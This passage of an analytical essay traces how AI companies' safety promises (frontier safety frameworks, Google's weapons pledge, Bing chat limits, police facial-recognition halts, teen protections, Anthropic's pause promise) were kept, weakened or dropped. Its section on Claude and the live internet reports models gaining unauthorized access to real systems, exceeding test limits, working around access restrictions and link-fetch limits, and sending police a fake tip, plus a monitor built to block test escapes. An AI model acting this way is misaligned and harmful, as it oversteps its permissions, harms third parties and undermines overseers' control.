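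Zhu made the final decisions on how to code the changes, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass. Claude models also did all the checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two of these models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. It is a little awkward that Anthropic's model helped judge Anthropic's promises, which account for 117 of the 306 changes. When Anthropic's changes are excluded, 67 percent of the rest are still weakenings.

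### Did the companies weaken their promises or correct them?

A company might reasonably reply that its first thresholds were guesses. Stelling and colleagues allow that some changes may reflect learning that the original commitments were badly calibrated. If so, we shouldn't expect companies to strengthen their commitments as often as they weaken them, because a company that promised too much out of inexperience would mostly correct this by promising less.

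Some of the changes do look like corrections. In its first framework, Meta said it would not release a model whose tests showed a high risk. The second allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level. This is a weakening under Zhu's rules, but the new clause also specifies the evidence Meta needs, which the old one did not.

Other changes are harder to defend in this way. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", then replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates". In December 2025, xAI's framework allowed a model to be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Six months later, the framework had no such figure. The threshold was poor, since a model could pass while giving dishonest answers 49 percent of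 the time. But a correction would normally replace a bad threshold with a better one, and these changes leave outsiders with less to check. If both companies decided that nobody yet knows the right number, they could have said so.

Badly set thresholds can also explain only some of the changes. Of the roughly 480 material changes, counting additions, 69 concerned thresholds and triggers, while 86 concerned governance, such as who reviews a decision. A company may learn from testing that a threshold is too low, but it is less clear why testing would give it a reason to stop naming the committee in charge.

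Companies could also reply that a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice. Stelling and colleagues agree that a developer might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. But the wording matters even if practice doesn't change at first. Tarn could write "may" instead of "will" and still test every model. If it later skipped a test, though, it would not have broken a promise, and nobody at the company would have to defend the decision.

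### Document, clause and practice

The framework documents have lasted best. Zhu mentions no developer that has abandoned its framework, and seven of the twelve have kept theirs at least partly up to date. The other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) have never revised theirs, so those frameworks may survive mainly because nobody has had a reason to revise them. The practice of publishing a framework has not spread much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading companies that summer, found frameworks at only five. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed the Seoul pledge but published no framework.

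Individual clauses have fared worse, especially the promise to stop developing or releasing a model, which can make a company lose its place in the market. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer noted that all the developers now excuse themselves from applying their commitments strictly when rivals do not follow similar practices. Yet the four companies' joint promise not to develop or deploy such a model is still on the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the government last updated in February 2025 to add signatories.

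The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. This is a reason for caution about the grades, the highest of which was a C+ for Anthropic. It matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check that by comparing the old texts with the new.

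We know least about what companies do in practice, and the evidence is mixed. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safety frameworks are meant to produce this kind of response, and it came after the Seoul deadline had passed. But OpenAI disclosed to the institute that outside testers had finished only after some period of broad use inside the company. When the institute asked companies how far they had carried out their frameworks, Anthropic and Meta answered that most of their policies were in operation, and the institute recorded OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress. It could not independently verify what the companies told it.

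## What happened to promises made after a particular incident?

A promise made after a single incident is easier to trace than a safety framework. The earliest of five examples is a pledge Google made in 2018.

### Google and weapons

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense program that used AI to analyze drone footage. When Google's employees learned in 2018 that the company was working on it, thousands signed a letter of protest and some resigned. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

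Google made the promise on June 7, 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles. They listed four applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate principles of international law (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*).

This was less than the protesters had wanted. They had asked Google to stay out of the business of war, but Pichai said in the same announcement that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment. Attention soon faded, and Google moved closer to the Pentagon. A later letter to the company from Senator Markey's office cites a November 2021 Wired article titled "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon".

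The list was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025, but Google removed it on February 4. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that this was just weeks after Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration. The clause had lasted six years and eight months. Google kept the document it belonged to, in a new version.

Google gave its reasons in a blog post the same day. It said the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 (quoted in Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*) and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (reported in Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Google did not draw attention to the missing list in the post, and journalists found the change by comparing the page with earlier copies.

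Google's staff seem most likely to have sustained the pledge in between. They had forced the company to make it, and for some years a team called Responsible Innovation reviewed new projects against the principles. That looks like the power loop described earlier, in which a promise creates an office that then defends it. If so, the loop had weakened well before 2025. Google broke up the team early in 2024, after its leader left. That April it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it fired more in the following days. No revolt like the one in 2018 stopped the company from dropping the list.

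Inertia explains the same record with fewer assumptions. For years the pledge barely restricted Google's business, because the company could sell the Pentagon ordinary cloud services without doing anything the pledge forbade. Nobody had much reason to reconsider it until military demand for AI grew and the political climate changed. The pledge then lapsed at what seems to have been its first serious review, as we would expect if inertia had sustained it. It is hard for outsiders to tell the two explanations apart, since fear of the staff may be why no review happened sooner.

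### Bing's conversation limit

Microsoft opened the chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers in early February 2023, and within days the chatbot was producing threats and declarations of love. The company admitted that it had not "entirely" foreseen people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was trying out other remedies, such as letting users restart a conversation or adjust the chatbot's tone.

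Microsoft set the limit on February 17 and began raising it within days. A turn is one user question and the chatbot's reply.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Both limits had risen sixfold in 104 days. The daily limit loosened even more than that, because ordinary search queries stopped counting toward it on February 24 (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023).

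Microsoft never presented Bing Chat's turn limit as permanent. It justified the original limit of five turns per session by saying that the vast majority of people found their answer within five, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). When it allowed a sixth turn, the Bing team wrote that it intended "to bring back longer chats", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Executives announced most of the later changes on Twitter. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* counted the increase to eight among the changes that Microsoft did not promote in a press release or blog post.

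This fits a functional explanation, since Microsoft relaxed the limit as other remedies replaced it. By early March users could choose the chatbot's tone, and on March 8 the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited the engineers' "steady progress" for raising the limit to ten turns, in a message quoted by Digital Trends (2023). If the fault was disappearing, the restriction was becoming unnecessary, and removing it did not break a promise.

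But users had also complained loudly, and a search engine that stops answering after five questions sends people to its rivals. Microsoft first raised the limit only four days after imposing it, which left little time to fix the model. To tell whether the company raised it because of better engineering or because customers were annoyed, an outsider would need to know how often the chatbot turned hostile at each conversation length.

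The increases slowed once the limit had stopped bothering most people. The limit went from 5 turns to 20 in the first five weeks, then took almost ten more weeks to reach 30, the figure given in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). By the time Microsoft renamed the product Copilot that November, the conversation limit had become a minor product setting that few people would have thought of as a safety measure.

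### Facial recognition and the police

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Protests against police violence spread across the United States. Facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death, but civil rights groups had warned for years that the software was more likely to misidentify people with darker skin. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had found that Amazon's software, Rekognition, matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots. Amazon disputed the test. The protests gave these warnings a force they had lacked for two years.

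Three companies responded within four days. On June 8 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company would stop selling the technology. On June 10 Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition and said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft said on June 11 that it would not sell the technology to police departments until a national law governed it.

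Congress passed no such law. On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before Amazon's one-year halt was due to end, the company extended it until further notice, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Amazon gave no reason, according to an Associated Press story carried by WHDH.

Unlike Google's pledge, which would stay in force unless somebody removed it, Amazon's had an end date and would lapse unless somebody renewed it. Inertia therefore can't explain how Amazon's pledge survived its first year, because someone at the company had to decide to continue it.

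The most likely reason is that the pressure continued. The street protests had died down, but campaigners were still at work. On the day of the extension, the ACLU (2021) called the threats from police use of the technology "identical today". Amazon employees had also pressed for a halt. Several states and cities had passed bans or limits, and Biometric Update mentioned that King County, Washington, where Amazon has one of its main offices, was considering another. These pressures amount to a constant cause, and most of them would have existed even if Amazon had never halted its sales.

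Keeping the halt also cost Amazon little. Police departments can only have been a tiny part of the market for its cloud services, and resuming sales would have drawn headlines in return for very little revenue. Since 2021 the halt has had no end date, so inertia could now sustain it, which wasn't possible before.

In May 2024 Microsoft extended its promise to a product that did not exist in 2020, writing a ban on facial recognition by US police departments into the terms for its Azure OpenAI service. This required a fresh decision, so it is better evidence that the rule still had force than an old blog post would be. IBM took a contract in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. It maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 letter, which gave up only "general purpose" facial recognition. IBM could therefore return to part of the business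 without withdrawing the letter, which is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother sued the company that October, and on the day the suit became public Character.AI announced new protections for minors, including stricter filters and a message that directs users to a suicide hotline. More families sued. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters starting November 25.

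OpenAI's case began when a 16-year-old in California killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company on August 26. OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, and in January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates a user's age and applies the teenage settings when the estimate is uncertain.

So, unlike the Bing limit, the protections at both companies became stricter after the first announcement. Each new lawsuit brought the deaths back into the news, so public attention had little chance to fade. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also ordered both companies to explain how they protect minors.

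A lawsuit works as a constant cause for as long as it lasts, producing hearings, demands for documents and legal bills whether or not newspapers cover it. It may also start a loop. Once a company has introduced a protection, removing it creates evidence that the company knew of the danger and chose to accept it, and this legal risk grows with every protection the company adds. The California parents made this kind of argument in October 2025, when they amended their suit to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide before their son died. A lawyer advising either company would be unlikely to recommend loosening the rules for minors again.

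After the same public alarm, OpenAI kept tightening ChatGPT's rules for teenagers, whose deaths had brought the most legal and political pressure, but loosened them for adults. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that it would now relax the restrictions for adults in most cases. The contrast is only suggestive evidence that pressure kept the rules in place, since almost everyone agrees that teenagers need more protection, and adults had asked for fewer restrictions.

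In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued over its ties to the company, agreed to settle several of the cases. That removed part of the pressure. But a California law on companion chatbots had taken effect on January 1, requiring companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks. Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for minors goes beyond the law, so it is the better test of whether a promise can sustain itself. Keeping the ban may not cost the company much, because by its own account minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

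### Claude and the live internet

The most recent promise followed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone beyond the limits of its own tests. This happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

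Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases on October 9. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these actions much less serious than the earlier incidents and reported minimal effects.

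The case that drew the most attention involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On July 18 it was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it found a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

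Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic restores access after confirming this, it will have kept its promise.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and some of the riskier training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes what the company did during the pause. It built an automated monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved the riskiest tests to better isolated systems. By the end of August, the cybersecurity evaluations and most of the training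 had resumed.

The pauses ended within weeks, but they led to new rules for testing. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of rules. Under these rules, cybersecurity tests should run without internet access by default, and the tester should check the isolation before every evaluation. The UK institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. Rules like these could easily outlast the suspension because they are part of how testers set up their work.

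Less than two months after the announcement, nobody can tell what will sustain the suspension or end it. But the explanations discussed earlier lead to different predictions.

| What sustains the suspension | What we should expect |
|---|---|
| The original pressure | It lasts while police, officials and journalists keep asking, and ends once they stop, even if the monitoring is no better |
| A new outside pressure | It lasts as long as the government insists on such precautions, and returns if Anthropic lifts it too early |
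| Inertia | It lasts until a team needs a live website for an important test, then ends without much argument |
| A self-replicating loop | Testing offline remains normal even after the monitoring has proved itself |
| The function it serves | It ends when the monitoring works, and returns if the behavior does |

Anthropic's stated condition matches the last row, and so does what happened in August. Published figures on how often the monitoring caught such behavior before Anthropic restored access would help confirm this. If access came back just before a major model release, without those figures, the first row would look more plausible.

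Inertia seems unlikely to sustain the suspension for long. Many of the tasks people give AI agents involve real websites, so offline tests are less realistic, and somebody will soon have a reason to object. But the same inconvenience could start a loop if teams that have to work offline build copies of websites for their models to practice on. Once those copies exist, the next test is easier to run offline than it would have been in September.

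AI companies may already face a new outside pressure. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosures to a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, and the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) describes a duty to report security incidents. A duty to report doesn't oblige anybody to test offline, but it makes the next incident more damaging for the company, which could not keep it secret.

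Only Anthropic knows whether its internal tests are offline. In its August post, the company mentions plans for an independent review of the summer's incidents by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A similar review of the suspension would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met its own condition.

### Size of the incident or lasting support?

| Promise | Latest known position | Lasting support | Cost of keeping it |
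|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Removed in February 2025 | Staff, whose influence declined | Low at first, then rising |
| Bing's conversation limit, 2023 | Six times looser by June 2023 | None | High, since it annoyed users daily |
| Halts on police facial recognition, 2020 | Amazon's open-ended since 2021, Microsoft's extended to a new product in 2024, IBM's read narrowly | Campaigners and local laws | Low |
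| Protections for minors, from 2024 | Stricter by January 2026 than at the start | Lawsuits, then legislation | Moderate |
| Anthropic's offline testing, 2026 | Announced in October 2026 | Possibly the White House | Likely to be high |

At first glance, promises made after more serious incidents seem to last longer. The Bing episode was the least serious of the first four incidents, and the restriction that followed it was loosened the fastest. The promises made after the deaths of teenagers and of George Floyd have held up better.

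Promises prompted by the same incident have fared differently, and the size of the incident can't explain why. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all reacted to the same protests in the same week, yet three years later IBM was building a face-matching system while Microsoft was adding its ban to new products. OpenAI relaxed its restrictions for adults while tightening them for minors.

Lasting support and a low burden on the company explain the outcomes better. The protections for minors had the strongest support, from plaintiffs who could go to court, and they are the only commitments of the four that clearly became stricter. The halts on facial recognition had weaker support but required companies to give up little. Google's pledge lasted while the company gave up little by keeping it, and ended when keeping it meant giving up a lot and its defenders had lost influence. The Bing limit was a heavy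 burden from the first day and had no organized defenders.

The size of the harm may still matter indirectly. A death gives a family grounds to sue, while a rude chatbot or an unpopular military contract gives nobody a comparable claim. A serious harm may therefore help a promise last by giving some people both a reason and the legal means to keep pressing after everyone else has stopped thinking about it. The Rana Plaza agreements fit this explanation, since the one that survived was the one unions could enforce.

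These five cases were hand-picked, so they can show what can happen but not how often. They are well-known promises by large companies, and journalists noticed when most of them changed. A small developer's promise could lapse without anyone writing about it. The cost column involves some guesswork, because none of the companies has published what its promise cost, and a promise can seem more expensive once we know it was dropped.

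The wording of a promise was also a poor guide to how long it would last. Google set no end date for its pledge and eventually withdrew it. Amazon made its promise for one year and renewed it before the year was over.

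## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Few developers have promised to give up more. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it faced the situation it worried about most, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals carried on.

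### The promise and its exception

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matched each level to what a model could do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards, which meant stronger barriers against misuse and against theft of its weights. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

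Suppose a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold in March and the safeguards will not be ready until July. The model has to wait four months, and so does any stronger one. If the safety team finishes in February, the promise causes no delay. So every manager who wants an early release has a reason to help the safety team finish on time.

The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that this made the whole promise conditional in principle, although the exception was in a footnote and many readers thought the promise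 was binding.

The policy's creating cause was a forecast by the people who ran Anthropic. No accident or scandal preceded the policy, and in 2023 large language models were essentially chat interfaces. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted to deal with risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. The company gave this explanation while dropping the promise, so it may be tidier than the company's thinking in 2023.

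The pressure from an incident usually fades, but the worry behind this promise came from a forecast and did not fade. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive throughout, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. The creating cause was still present when the promise lapsed, so either it had never been enough by itself to sustain the promise or it no longer outweighed the disadvantages of keeping it.

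### The support Anthropic expected

Anthropic had hoped the policy would change the conditions around it. The company says it expected four kinds of support, which arrived very unevenly.

| Expected support | What had happened by February 2026 | What it could help to sustain |
|---|---|---|
| The policy would push Anthropic's own teams to build safeguards | They built them, and ASL-3 had been in operation since May 2025 | The existing safeguards |
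| Rivals would adopt similar policies | Eleven other companies had published frameworks | The document |
| Thresholds would create agreement about the dangers | Test results were too ambiguous to persuade many people | Little |
| Governments would act as the dangers became clear | California, New York and the EU had moved to require published frameworks, but the US federal government had done little | The document |

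The policy had real support inside Anthropic. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its engineers developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and the company found the cost reasonable. But Anthropic did not always follow the policy when it was inconvenient. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led to rushed work, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026).

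Rivals did imitate the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. The mechanism also favors practices that recruits can easily observe, such as publishing a policy. A promise to pause has no visible effect until someone has to keep it.

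The hope for agreement about the dangers failed because tests could not clearly show how great the risk was. Anthropic had imagined that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies. But its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and those tests alone did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

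AI research posed the same difficulty. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Zhu compared the new version with the previous one clause by clause and found that Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 69 earlier commitments, strengthened 4 and left 9 materially unchanged. It had also added 26. Anthropic had already loosened the policy in the 2024 revision, when it weakened, removed or relocated 47 of 73 commitments, although it also strengthened 10.

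Some changes had no obvious connection to pausing. Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Zhu found neither change mentioned in the company's long explanation.

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable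 state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Another reason was that the old policy discouraged the company from being candid about whether a model had crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have brought very costly safeguards or a pause.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft by state-level attackers, which had been a future requirement, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The general promise to pause is gone, and an appendix sets out narrower commitments that depend on competitors.

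| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
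| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counted as highly capable in version 3.0 if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would lose most by pausing in that situation, which may well be the usual one, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" in an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

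Anthropic offered more information in place of the old promise. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models that only its staff can use and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version.

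Anthropic has used both. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is long and detailed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. The roadmap has a better chance of forming a loop than the old promise did, because Anthropic has to set new goals whenever it achieves the existing ones, and outsiders can see when it misses a date.

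### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Readers soon objected to parts of the new text. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, goes a little further by promising that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. This promise is hard to break, because Anthropic can consider a pause and then decide against one.

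Some of the updates tightened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has withheld material from a public report. But it also narrowed who is guaranteed the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for highly capable models twice. One way to meet it now is for AI's contribution to research to double the overall rate of AI progress. This is a demanding standard, and doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet it. If a normal year brings gains equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year at double speed has to bring two years of gains, equivalent to using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

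Anthropic reached this threshold sooner than many people would have guessed in February. It declared in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, while agreeing that they posed little catastrophic risk.

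Under the appendix, Anthropic must stop only if the threshold is met and it also has enough evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes there that it will often lack enough evidence.

Yet Anthropic did slow down that month. Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

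So Anthropic has kept a form of the practice after dropping the clause. It is hard to say how much this slows the company overall. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers had made their safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for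 the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Meta's first framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from a competitor could affect how Meta rated its own.

If nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's clause keeps its full safeguards in place, while Anthropic's appendix leaves it free to continue. OpenAI needs evidence that a rival has behaved badly before it can relax those safeguards. Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards and has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind.

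A small example from game theory shows why companies prefer conditional promises. The numbers are invented payoffs for one developer, and higher is better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 | 2 |

The developer gains by continuing, whatever the rival does. It gains 1 if the rival pauses (4 instead of 3) and 2 if the rival continues (2 instead of 0). Suppose that breaking a promise to pause damages the developer's reputation by 1.5. That is enough to make the developer keep the promise if the rival pauses, but not if the rival continues. The same concern for reputation can therefore sustain a promise that is conditional on the rival pausing, but not an unconditional one.

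More rivals make the condition harder to meet. If each of five competitors has an 80 percent chance of pausing, and they decide independently, the chance that all five pause is about 33 percent.

### A correction, a broken promise or competition?

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change, but came to regard it as mostly an honest correction. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

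The ambiguous tests and the RAND report support this view, since both suggest that Anthropic had promised things it did not know how to do. But it could have corrected the policy without giving up so much. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain level, neither of which would have depended on what competitors did.

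People who call it a broken promise can point to the timing. The old policy required Anthropic to publish an affirmative case, an argument showing how it had reduced a model's risks, if the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic removed this threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. It had also let many people believe that the promise to pause was firmer than the footnote allowed. In its defense, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 anyway and announced the end of the promise openly. Its Seoul commitment is a harder problem, because it promised there to respect its own risk thresholds and made no exception for careless rivals.

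Competition best explains which clauses survived. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain even if competitors didn't, and made the more burdensome ones conditional, much as its main rivals had done. Competition also explains why the promise lasted more than two years in an industry that was already competitive, since keeping it hardly constrained Anthropic until models came near the higher thresholds.

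But a company could still stop despite competition. The six-week delay in November was unilateral, and Amodei called it very substantial for a race this close. Competition seems to limit how long a company is willing to stop, and the old promise set no limit on how long a pause could last.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that its rivals would keep going at the same speed if it paused. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to build more powerful systems leads others to race. If so, a pause might slow its rivals a little, and Anthropic would lose less ground than it fears. No leading developer has paused long enough to show how the others would react.

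### Missing support or too much competition?

In the same revision, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and dropped its promise to pause, although both belonged to the same policy and the company faced the same rivals. The safeguards had filters, procedures and staff behind them, which made the next round of protection easier to add, while the promise to pause had produced nothing comparable. This is what we would expect if a utilitarian loop had formed around the safeguards only. The comparison is imperfect, because ASL-3 was also much less of a burden on the company than a long pause would have been.

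The other possible loops did not protect the promise either. Imitation and new laws supported the document but put little pressure on Anthropic to keep this clause. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, might have become the clause's defender, like the head of testing at Tarn. But under Anthropic's rules, this officer also proposes changes to the policy, together with the chief executive. Outside readers complained quickly, but the response was only a reminder that Anthropic may pause if it wants to.

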